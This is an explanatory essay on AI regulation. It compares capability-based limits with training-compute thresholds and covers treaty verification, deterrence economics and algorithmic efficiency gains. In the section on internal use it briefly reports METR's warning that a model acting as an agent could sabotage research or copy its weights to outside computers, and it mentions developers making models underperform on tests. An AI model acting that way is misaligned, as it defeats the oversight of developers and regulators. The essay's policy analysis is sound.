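# Whether capability-based AI limits can constrain training or only deployment

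## What is a capability-based limit, and at which stages could it apply?

A capability-based limit is a rule that forbids or restricts an artificial intelligence (AI) model because of what the model can do. Such a rule might cover any model that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help or guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A limit on training compute instead depends on how much calculation went into making the model, regardless of what the model can do. Legislators, treaty drafters and AI companies have written rules of both kinds for general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

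Developers can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, so they can tell in advance whether a compute-based limit applies. To tell whether a capability-based limit applies, they usually need a model to test. Some critics conclude that capability-based limits can govern only release. Others hold that these limits can also govern training, possession of a finished model and the developer's own use of it.

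### The life of a model

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in a neural network. Training adjusts these numbers over many examples so that the network makes fewer mistakes. The finished weights are stored in a computer file, so anyone who copies the file has the model.

Development begins with planning. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a model's first large training run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The developer therefore has to reserve hardware and money well in advance, which roughly fixes the model's training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines this as the total number of operations a computer performs to train the model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One Nvidia A100 chip can perform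 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week, and multiplying that by the number of chips gives the total for a one-week run.

Pre-training, the first large training run, exposes the model to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, from which it gains general knowledge and learns to use language. During the run, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a usable model that staff can test while training continues.

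In post-training, which follows pre-training, developers train the model further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that this kind of fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the compute used for pre-training, and they advised regulators to leave it out when counting training compute. That advice is now outdated. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe post-training since late 2024 as increasingly critical and resource-intensive, and much of the recent gain in ability has come from it.

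Developers alternate between post-training and testing. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, including in dangerous fields such as hacking or biology. Its result depends partly on the testers, because a model that fails when given a bare question may succeed with tools, better instructions or a little more training. Elicitation is the effort to draw out the most a model can do.

The developer can then use the model inside its own organisation, for example to write software or run experiments, which is called internal use or internal deployment. Release means making the model available to outsiders, either through an online service or by publishing the weights for anyone to download. With an online service, the developer keeps the weights and can watch for misuse or withdraw access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall a model once its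 weights are published, and that users can more easily remove its safeguards.

The stages overlap in practice, as the American developer Anthropic's April 2026 account of its model Claude Mythos Preview shows. Early signs during training suggested very strong general abilities, which worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before letting staff use an early version widely. Internal use began on February 24. Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Staff had been testing and using versions of the model for weeks before any outsider could buy access.

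Because one model yields many versions, a law has to define what counts as the same model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything the developer does to a model from the start of the large pre-training run, before or after it goes on sale, as part of a single lifecycle. On this reading, a half-trained checkpoint and the finished product are the same model.

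### Five acts a rule can forbid

A rule about dangerous models could forbid any of five acts: starting a training run, continuing it, keeping the weights, using the model internally, or releasing it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American group that expects catastrophe from superhuman AI built with present methods. Its draft treaty would forbid anyone from starting a training run of more than 10^24 FLOP (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). By 2025, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount.

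The same draft shows how a rule can forbid a developer from continuing to train a model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from inspectors, who could request model data at chosen checkpoints and pause the run if the findings alarmed them. The draft also bars post-training above 10^23 FLOP, which would limit how much a developer could add to an existing model's capabilities.

Stopping a training run leaves the weights on a disk, where staff can use them and thieves can copy them, so a rule can forbid keeping the weights. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill that American legislators Sanders and Casar put forward in September 2026, proposes a federal agency that would supervise the destruction of any superintelligent system.

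Rules on internal use are harder to picture because outsiders see so little of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts models used inside AI companies among those the public and policymakers know least about. A law could require something like Anthropic's voluntary 24-hour review, so that a company could not use a model with certain abilities internally until the model had passed.

Release is the most familiar stage for a rule, since medicines and aircraft also need permission before they reach the public. The Sanders and Casar bill would likewise require federal approval before advanced systems are deployed, once a temporary pause on their development has ended (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Associated Press). The bill is unlikely to pass Congress.

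The choice among these acts matters because a ban on an early one also prevents the later ones. A ban on training a model prevents anyone from keeping, using or releasing it, whereas a ban on release still lets the developer train the model, keep the file and use it in-house. Lawyers call a rule *ex ante* if it applies before an act or a harm and *ex post* if it applies afterwards, and only an *ex ante* rule can stop a training run before it starts.

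### One model under two kinds of rule

Suppose a developer plans a model called Heron and books 20,000 A100 chips for eight weeks. At full speed, the training run would use about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Chips run slower than that in practice, but even at 40% of full speed the run would use about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or a ban apply. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, a general-purpose model that takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" unless its developer shows otherwise (a rebuttable presumption). The Commission's guidelines tell developers to estimate compute before the large training run begins, so if Heron's makers intend to sell it in Europe, they will know before that run whether it will cross the threshold. Once they know it will, Article 52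 gives them two weeks to notify the Commission.

When they file the notice, Heron's developers may argue that it is an exception. Under the guidelines, they can submit forecasts of its test results. The exception depends on whether Heron will match or exceed the most advanced models at the time, a standard that rises as the field advances. A promise to add safeguards does not count in their favour, and their duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If their first estimate had been below 10^25 FLOP, they would still have had to keep counting compute, because post-training adds to the total.

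A capability-based limit that applied to Heron might ban any model that can break into a well-defended company network on its own. When the developer books the chips, there are no weights to test, so anyone assessing the model can only predict what it will be able to do. In the fourth week, engineers save a checkpoint, connect it to standard hacking tools and test it on a practice network, where it fails. The model that comes out of pre-training in the eighth week also fails. After three weeks of reinforcement learning on programming tasks, Heron succeeds in one attempt out of five. A month later, an outside team writes a better scaffold, which is software that lets the model plan, keep notes and run several copies of itself at once. With this scaffold, Heron usually succeeds.

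It is unclear when Heron broke this law, because only the elicitation, not the weights, changed between the developer's last test and the outside team's success. Goemans and colleagues point to similar real cases, such as Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that joined a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It was the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw. Goemans and colleagues argue that a model's maximum capability is becoming too hard for testers to determine, and that an elicitation standard could instead specify how much capability an actor with given resources could draw out of the model in a given time.

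Legal wording can cover some of this. The Sanders and Casar bill covers systems that exhibit human-level ability across a broad range of tasks *or can easily be modified to exhibit it*. Under a similar phrase, Heron might have been illegal a month sooner, before anyone had written the scaffold, though somebody would still have had to judge how easy the modification was. Whatever the wording, Heron first passed a test in its eleventh week, when the developer had already finished pre-training and had the weights.

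### Triggers and limits

Heron may continue training after it notifies the Commission, because the European compute threshold triggers duties for the developer without capping training. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A limit is a prohibition, such as the one in MIRI's draft treaty, which would make Heron's run illegal from the outset.

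Capability can also serve either purpose. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each adopted a safety framework with capability thresholds. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises these frameworks as triggering stronger security and stronger deployment controls when a model reaches a threshold. The Sanders and Casar bill would instead forbid anyone to develop or deploy a system with the listed abilities, with a penalty of up to 20 years in prison.

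| What the rule measures | Crossing the line triggers duties | Crossing the line is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU AI Act, 10^25 FLOP | MIRI's draft treaty, 10^24 FLOP |
| Capability | Safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Sanders and Casar's bill |

The distinction is less firm in practice than in the table. A duty can work as a ban if the developer cannot fulfil it. For example, a company that must protect its weights against foreign intelligence services, but cannot, has to stop at some stage. A developer can also hold back when no rule requires it to. Anthropic stated that its decision not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available did not stem from the requirements of its own framework.

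### From compute to capability

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) found that, as of January 2025, thresholds written specifically for AI had been based mainly on the amount of computation used in training. Compute is easy to measure, and a developer can measure it early, but it was always a proxy for what regulators cared about. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, questioned whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* quoted his remark to dispute it.

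Training compute has since become a less reliable stand-in for capability, because developers can reach the same capability with less and less of it. Better algorithms account for part of this, and extra computation at the time of use, which lets a model reason at length before answering, accounts for more. Goemans and colleagues cite one such technique that brought Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, level with larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) adds that governments can monitor chips much more easily than research on algorithms, so any compute outside their control can produce more capable AI as algorithms improve. MIRI, whose proposed treaty relies on compute, accepts this point and would let a technical body revise the thresholds and restrict some kinds of research.

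A rule based on the dangerous ability itself would not go out of date in this way, and it would apply to a small, cheap model as readily as to a large one. People disagree about whether such a rule can govern only a model's release, or also decisions to start or continue training it, keep it, and use it internally.

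## Why might a limit measured after training govern only release?

The argument that a capability-based limit can govern only release has four steps:

1. A rule can stop an act only if someone can recognise the breach before the act is over.
2. People recognise a model's capabilities by testing it after training.
3. When training starts, therefore, nobody can recognise a breach of a capability-based limit.
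4. Such a limit therefore cannot stop training. It can govern only what comes later, namely release.

Heim and Koessler compared ways of choosing which models to regulate. They wrote that capability evaluations "can only be conducted during and after development", whereas compute can be estimated beforehand. They thought forecasts of capability were probably still very unreliable, because forecasters disagreed so much. They therefore wanted to use compute as the first filter, and capability tests later to decide which safeguards a model needs.

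Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty with commentary. They say they would rather limit training by what the resulting system can do, but they settled for limiting compute because "no one has the technical ability to confidently predict" those capabilities before training.

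Other authors doubt that evaluations are good enough even for finished models. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that evaluations miss dangers nobody thought to test for, so it rejects them as the main trigger for a pause in AI development. It would still use them to adjust a compute threshold over time.

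A lawyer's essay, *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, finds the same weakness in existing law. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work.) Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain systems, such as those for social scoring, but the essay points out that a company may still build one internally, which it calls "deterrence, not prevention". The essay argues for a ban that takes effect before any harm, and suggests drawing the line at abilities such as a "demonstrable ability to replicate, deceive, or seize resources". Such a ban would precede the harm but would still apply only after training, because a system has to be built before it can demonstrate an ability.

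### Where the conclusion goes too far

The last step of the argument omits keeping the weights and using the model internally, which also happen after training. A law could forbid either based on the same test that would block release.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains why such a law might be needed. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, observes that testing before sale suits cars and toys because most of the risk falls on the customer, but a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model, and a model working as an agent could pursue goals nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to outside computers. METR recommends that, at a minimum, developers test for dangerous capabilities before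 widespread internal use.

So the argument shows at most that a capability-based limit cannot prevent a training run from starting. That is still a serious weakness for people who worry about a dangerous model existing at all. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes a developer that learns from its own tests that a new model is dangerous and decides not to release it. The model is still in the laboratory and could leak, as Meta's LLaMA did. For the same reason, METR considers training much less reversible than internal use or release.

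Limits on training compute have the opposite gap. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes compute thresholds as a useful first screen but not as a way to govern what happens after training.

The earlier steps are also open to question. Testing a checkpoint might reveal a breach while training can still be stopped, and a good enough forecast might predict one before training begins. Legislators can also change what counts as a breach. Carlsmith thinks it should be illegal for a company to take the next potentially dangerous step in development until a neutral third party has certified that it meets clear safety standards. Under such a law, an inspector could see on the first day of a training run that a company has no certificate. But the certifier would still have to judge what an untrained model will be able to do.

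### Punishing the finished model

The first step is true only of rules that work by physically stopping people. Many laws work by deterrence. A tax inspector sees a false return only after someone has filed it, but the prospect of a penalty keeps many people honest. Similarly, if the law punishes possession of a model that fails a test, a company has a reason not to train one, even though inspectors will run the test only after training.

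Carlsmith expects deterrence to work reasonably well within one country. When a government outlaws an activity and seriously tries to enforce the ban, it usually at least deters people strongly. Governments already forbid some research on chemical and biological weapons, though the temptation to continue in secret would be greater with AI. Deterrence is much harder between rival states, because each would have to detect secret research in the other's territory.

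In *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, the economist Steven Shavell (1993) classified methods of enforcement partly by the stage at which they apply. A fence keeps a trespasser out, a fine punishes trespassing, and a claim for damages follows if the trespasser tramples the crops. A penalty for possessing a forbidden model resembles the fine, since it comes after the training run (*ex post*) but can come before the model has hurt anyone (*ex ante*).

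### Regulation and liability

Much of the debate about AI law concerns whether to set requirements in advance (regulation) or make companies pay for the harm they cause (liability). Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine which works better: whether the authorities or the companies know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for all the harm it did, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run.

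Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the first three into mathematics. A company spends an amount x on precautions. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar helps less than the one before. If an accident happens, it does harm h. Society does best when the cost of precautions plus the expected harm,

x + p(x) × h,

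is as small as possible. At that point, one more dollar of precautions prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

Under liability, the company faces a different sum. Victims sue successfully only with probability q, and the company cannot pay more than its assets, y. It therefore minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where min(h, y) means whichever of the two is smaller. In other words, it takes the precautions that would be right for a smaller accident.

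Suppose an AI developer has assets of $50 billion, its model could do $1 trillion of harm, and there is a 50% chance that victims could trace the harm to the developer and win in court. The developer then behaves as if the harm were 0.5 × $50 billion, or $25 billion, a fortieth of the real figure. Let the chance of disaster be 0.1/(1 + x), where x is the developer's spending on precautions in billions of dollars, so the chance is 10% if it spends nothing. Society would want the developer to spend $9 billion, which would cut the chance to 1%. Liability alone would lead it to spend about $0.6 billion, leaving the chance at about 6%.

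A court can normally make up for a low chance of being sued by multiplying the damages. Here it would have to double them to $2 trillion, which the developer could not pay. Once the possible harm exceeds a company's assets, any greater harm gives it no further reason to be careful. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Shavell also shows that a company that underestimates the risk will take even less care. In the worst case, human extinction, nobody would be left to enforce the law, as the lawyer points out in the essay.

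Regulation avoids these problems because a company must meet the standard before it operates, regardless of its assets or whether anyone would sue. But in Shavell's model the regulator does not know how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard to suit the average. Safe companies then spend too much on precautions and dangerous ones too little. A compute threshold has a similar fault because it does not measure what a model can do.

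Shavell found that regulation alone is best if companies are very unlikely to be sued or have very few assets compared with the harm they could do. If these problems are milder, combining regulation with liability works better, because liability pushes the more dangerous companies to do more than regulation requires. AI catastrophes seem to be among the severe cases, which favours rules that apply before the harm.

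A ban on possessing certain models is a rule of that kind. Shavell (2012) notes in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that authorities ordinarily check compliance with regulation whether or not harm has occurred. The developer would owe the fine as soon as inspectors found the model, even if nobody had been harmed or had sued. The fine could also be much smaller than $2 trillion, because a government that just wants to stop a training run only has to make it unprofitable.

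### A $5 billion training run

Even that can be difficult. Suppose a training run would earn its developer $5 billion after costs. The developer thinks there is a 20% chance that the model will cross a legal capability line, and a 50% chance that the authorities will find out if it does. The fine is $10 billion. The expected fine is

0.2 × 0.5 × $10 billion = $1 billion,

so the run still has an expected profit of $4 billion, and a developer that cares only about expected profit goes ahead.

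The government could also confiscate the model, so a developer it caught would lose the $5 billion too. (The developer would also lose what it spent on training, which these figures leave out.) Better inspection could raise the chance of detection to 100%. The table shows the effect of each change, and its last column shows how likely crossing the line would have to be for the developer to only break even.

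| Chance of detection | Penalty | Expected loss at a 20% chance of crossing | Expected profit left | Break-even chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fine | $1 billion | $4 billion | 100% |
| 50% | Fine and forfeiture | $1.5 billion | $3.5 billion | 67% |
| 100% | Fine | $2 billion | $3 billion | 50% |
| 100% | Fine and forfeiture | $3 billion | $2 billion | 33% |

Under the original rule, even a developer certain to cross the line would break even. With sure detection and forfeiture, the run stops being worthwhile once the chance of crossing exceeds one in three. At a 20% chance, the developer goes ahead in every row of the table. To deter a developer at that 20% chance, the government would need a fine of more than $50 billion under the original rule, or more than $20 billion with sure detection and forfeiture. A young company might be unable to pay either fine.

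Penalties of this size are therefore better at deterring companies that aim for a forbidden ability than companies that may develop one by accident. Scher and colleagues see this as a reason to cap compute, which they think also lowers the risk of "accidentally and irretrievably" crossing a dangerous threshold.

A fine too small to stop a training run can still change how the developer carries it out. Suppose the developer could spend $300 million to remove hacking material from the training data, reducing the chance of exceeding the limit from 20% to 5%. The expected fine would fall from $1 billion to $250 million, saving more than twice the cost of removing the material.

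Prison also changes the calculation, because an executive cannot treat a sentence as a business expense and the threat does not depend on the company's assets. In the essay, the lawyer expects an AGI ban to follow product-safety law, where the usual penalty is a fine, and fears that companies would simply budget for it. The Sanders and Casar bill, by contrast, includes prison terms. Judges and juries may hesitate to imprison someone for a result nobody could foresee, though the lawyer notes that some American export-control offences do not depend on intent.

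The 50% chance of detection may be too high. The authorities have to learn that the model exists, and then their tests have to reveal the ability. If each happens 70% of the time, the overall chance is 49%. Heim and Koessler warn that companies can choose tests on which their models do badly. A developer that will be punished for what its own tests find also has a reason to test less thoroughly. A government that relied on this kind of penalty would need its own testers, with enough access and time to draw out what the model can do.

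### The facts in dispute

The argument therefore depends largely on how well people can predict and detect capabilities. If a developer can tell before training that one design has a 5% chance of exceeding the limit and another a 60% chance, a strong penalty will make it drop the second. If a regulator can also tell, it can forbid the second design. If neither can, the penalty discourages all ambitious training runs, including those that would have turned out harmless.

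Timing matters too. A test part-way through training helps only if the ability has appeared by then, as Heron's had not.

Inspectors also cannot punish possession of a model they don't know exists, and METR complains that companies develop models in secret and announce them only on release. Confiscation works only if the authorities find every copy of the weights. If the developer hid a copy, or thieves stole one before the inspectors arrived, the dangerous model would remain in use even after the developer was punished.

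## What could limits on training compute do that capability tests cannot?

A data centre that trains a leading model is much harder to hide than the resulting file of weights, which inspectors may never find. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train such a model but only a few to run it. A government that wants to stop dangerous training therefore has a fairly small number of large sites to watch, whereas if it waits until the model exists, it has to watch every machine that could run a copy.

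### Counting operations

Heim and Koessler give much the same reasons for regulating compute as Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The most important one here is that a developer can estimate it before training. Heim and Koessler suggest working from the model's design and the amount of training data, rather than from the chips as in the earlier estimate for Heron. A standard language model takes about six operations for each parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. If Heron has 100 billion parameters and its developer plans to use 20 trillion tokens, the run will take

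6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP,

which matches the estimate from the chips. If the two figures had differed widely, an inspector would have had a reason to look for unreported work.

The amount of compute used rises steadily during a training run, so an inspector can predict well in advance when it will reach a limit. The inspector does not need to see the model. For example, a cloud company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, even if it knows nothing about the model's design or data. Capability tests, by contrast, may require access to details that developers want to keep secret.

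Compute limits are also hard to dodge. A company can have its model do badly on a capability test without losing the ability, but training with less compute and the same algorithms generally produces a weaker model, which is what the regulator wanted.

Finally, governments can enforce a compute limit by withholding chips, while a capability-based limit gives them nothing similar to withhold. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

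Compute is only loosely related to danger. More compute usually makes a model better at predicting its training data, better prediction usually brings more abilities, and more abilities usually bring more risk, but each link has exceptions. Heim and Koessler conclude that cruder measures should trigger lighter duties. Like Pistillo and colleagues, they want to use compute as a first filter and do not propose a ban based on it alone.

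### Watching a rival's data centres

A government can order a company in its own country to hand over a model for testing, but rival states cannot give each other such orders. A state that let foreign testers examine its best model thoroughly would risk revealing how it works or losing the weights. The state could also hand over a weakened copy, and the testers might not be able to tell.

Data centres are easier to check. Scher and colleagues measure their size in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. They think sites with more than 100,000 are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use, and that intelligence services could probably find sites with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Outsiders already estimate the capacity of data centres. In a November 2026 entry in *Our latest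 work*, the research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world.

Arms-control treaties have often limited quantities for similar reasons. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which left less room for argument than a ban on "dangerous" tests would have. Under the START I treaty of 1991 they carried out hundreds of inspections on each other's territory within a few years, despite their deep distrust.

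It is harder to prove that a country has no undeclared chips. Barnett notes that even an honest government would have to convince its rivals that its military sites contain none, and it may not want to let inspectors in. Smuggling makes this worse. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China illegally through Malaysia. Scher and colleagues give a 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s. At that price, $3 billion would buy roughly 96,000. If somebody connected them and ran them at 40% of full speed, they could perform 10^24 operations in about seven hours. This calculation overstates the danger, because smugglers charge more and sell to many buyers, but it shows why Barnett worries about the absolute number of untracked chips rather than their share of the world's total.

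### A treaty that limits compute

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed plan for using these properties. Its ban on training above 10^24 FLOP depends on a rule that would give each country 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s running at half speed with low-precision arithmetic would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level above which a run needs approval, and about two years to reach 10^24. People with small clusters could therefore do modest training without supervision, but would find it impractical to reach the forbidden level.

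A developer that wanted to train a model between those two levels would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list.

People could go on using existing models, so the inspectors would have to distinguish use from training. One method is to connect the chips with slow cables, which would allow ordinary use but not training, because training with the methods of 2025 requires chips to exchange data much faster. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure power consumption and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

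The treaty's authorities would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. The draft also allows up to 20 "challenge inspections" of suspected secret sites per country each year, with access within 24 hours. Each inspection would need unanimous approval from a council whose first members would be the United States and China, so under this draft either country could veto an inspection of itself. Both countries would also keep using their own intelligence services.

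The draft also restricts research, because developers could otherwise learn to build more capable models with the permitted compute. It would ban or supervise work on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. Research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical, so governments could interview many of them. Governments could also offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people looking for an entirely different kind of AI on ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

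A compute limit can work without anyone knowing how much training would produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody does know, and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous, so they chose a level that experience suggests is safe. It is slightly below the compute used to train strong models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A capability-based limit offers no such margin before training. Heim and Koessler nevertheless advise against banning training on the basis of compute, which is a crude measure.

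Because of this margin, the treaty would also block the training of many harmless models, although its technical body could grant exemptions, for example for self-driving cars. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. The proposal treats a 10% chance of human extinction as reason enough to stop, but acknowledges that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty.

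Capability tests still have a role in the plan. MIRI explains in its summary that the technical body could test new models and use the results to change the compute thresholds. Testing one model would then help determine which other models people may train.

### The same ability for less compute

Thresholds need changing because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the amount needed for some ability falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it is

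C(t) = C(0) / r^t.

Suppose training a model with a given ability takes 10^25 FLOP today, and the compute required falls threefold each year. After two years it would take about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and about a month later it would fall below MIRI's limit.

The threefold figure comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which compared 231 models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months. The data ended in 2023 and covered only pre-training. Newer estimates are higher. In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gave a best guess of tenfold a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% chance that the rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found a rate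 of 16-fold to 60-fold a year in models from 2023 to 2025, with a forecast of about 20-fold for the following year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Needed after two years (FLOP) | Time to fall from 10^25 to 10^24 | Time to fall from 10^25 to 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Epoch AI, data to 2023 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, best guess in 2026 | 1 × 10^23 | 1 year | 3 years |
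| 20 times | MIRI, forecast | 2.5 × 10^22 | 9 months | 2.3 years |
| 60 times | MIRI, highest estimate | 2.8 × 10^21 | 7 months | 1.7 years |

By Epoch AI's best guess, an ability that takes ten times the treaty's limit on training compute today could be trained within the limit in a year. Two years after that, a developer could train a model with the same ability without having to tell anyone.

These rates are uncertain because researchers have few models to compare and often have to guess how much compute went into them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that one of its methods, used carelessly, could yield an estimated improvement of 5^12 (about 244 million) times a year. MIRI's figures measure "catch-up" progress, or how quickly developers reduce the compute needed to reach a level that somebody has already reached. That rate is relevant to keeping a known ability rare,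 but less useful for predicting how soon a new ability will appear.

Some evidence also suggests that a cap would stay effective for longer than the table implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs grow. One was the switch to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the experiments, it was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If much of the past progress depended on larger training runs, capping their size would also slow the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the researchers had to extrapolate to 10^23. They also left out better data and post-training, which Epoch AI thinks matter a great deal, since models had improved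 over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

Sudden advances are another problem. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. A technical body that revised its thresholds once a year could update them much too late after another such discovery.

### Gains that a compute count misses

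Some methods add a lot of ability for little extra compute. In a comparison by Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. OpenAI had trained o1-high to reason at length, probably starting from GPT-4o. The additional training probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and the same amount of extra pre-training would have made almost no difference. For a while, a company could make a better model with less compute than its last one. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* records that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it put more post-training into a smaller model.

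MIRI's draft limits post-training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, which is 1% of the pre-training compute for a model pre-trained with 10^25 FLOP. The draft would forbid adding 10% to that model's compute but allow adding 1%, and developers publish too little about post-training for outsiders to know how much ability 1% could add.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". An early student called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. Regulators usually count only the student's training, so a student could stay well below a threshold that its teacher had crossed. But the student needs a capable teacher, so if a ban prevents anyone from training the first model with a dangerous ability, nobody can distil that ability into a smaller one.

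Training thresholds also leave out the compute spent when people use a model, and that use is getting cheaper. Roodman (2026) found in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of reaching a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In one example from Roodman and Bye (2026), *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, the cost of answering a GPQA Diamond question at 75% accuracy fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

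These are prices for using models, so they do not belong in the table of training compute. They also reflect competition and cheaper chips. *The Price of Progress* (2025) removes those effects and attributes a threefold improvement a year to better algorithms. Customers do not necessarily pay less, though. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price per completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models produce so much more text. This partly helps regulators. Barnett notes that if a model becomes dangerous only when it reasons at great length, its users may need large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

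Spreading training across many small clusters would hide the hardware itself. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, one cluster of 16 H100s takes two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so about 24 such clusters could do it in a month if they worked together without losing efficiency. The 24 clusters would cost about $12 million. The draft treaty would prohibit this because it counts chips that work together over a network as a single cluster, but inspectors would still have to find the chips. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but concedes that a skilled opponent might evade the traffic monitoring.

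### How much advance control is left

Governments could still limit training compute to delay abilities that no model has yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and Barnett notes that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. A state or company that wants to train a model well beyond today's best will probably need one of these large data centres, and other states can probably find it.

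Limits on training compute have much less control over abilities that already exist. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the most advanced models. A ban on large training runs would not remove those open models from people's computers.

Barnett thinks governments would find it difficult to locate chips after they have spread, and almost impossible to undo an advance in algorithms. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so Barnett recommends that even governments that do not want a ban yet start preparing now. They could require new chips to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. These measures would cost far less than a halt and would keep that option open.

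A treaty could also lower its thresholds as training becomes more efficient, but its inspectors would then have to watch more and more hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates this with a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022. If efficiency improved threefold each year, about 1,000 would have been enough in 2024. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a site with 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about one with 1,000.

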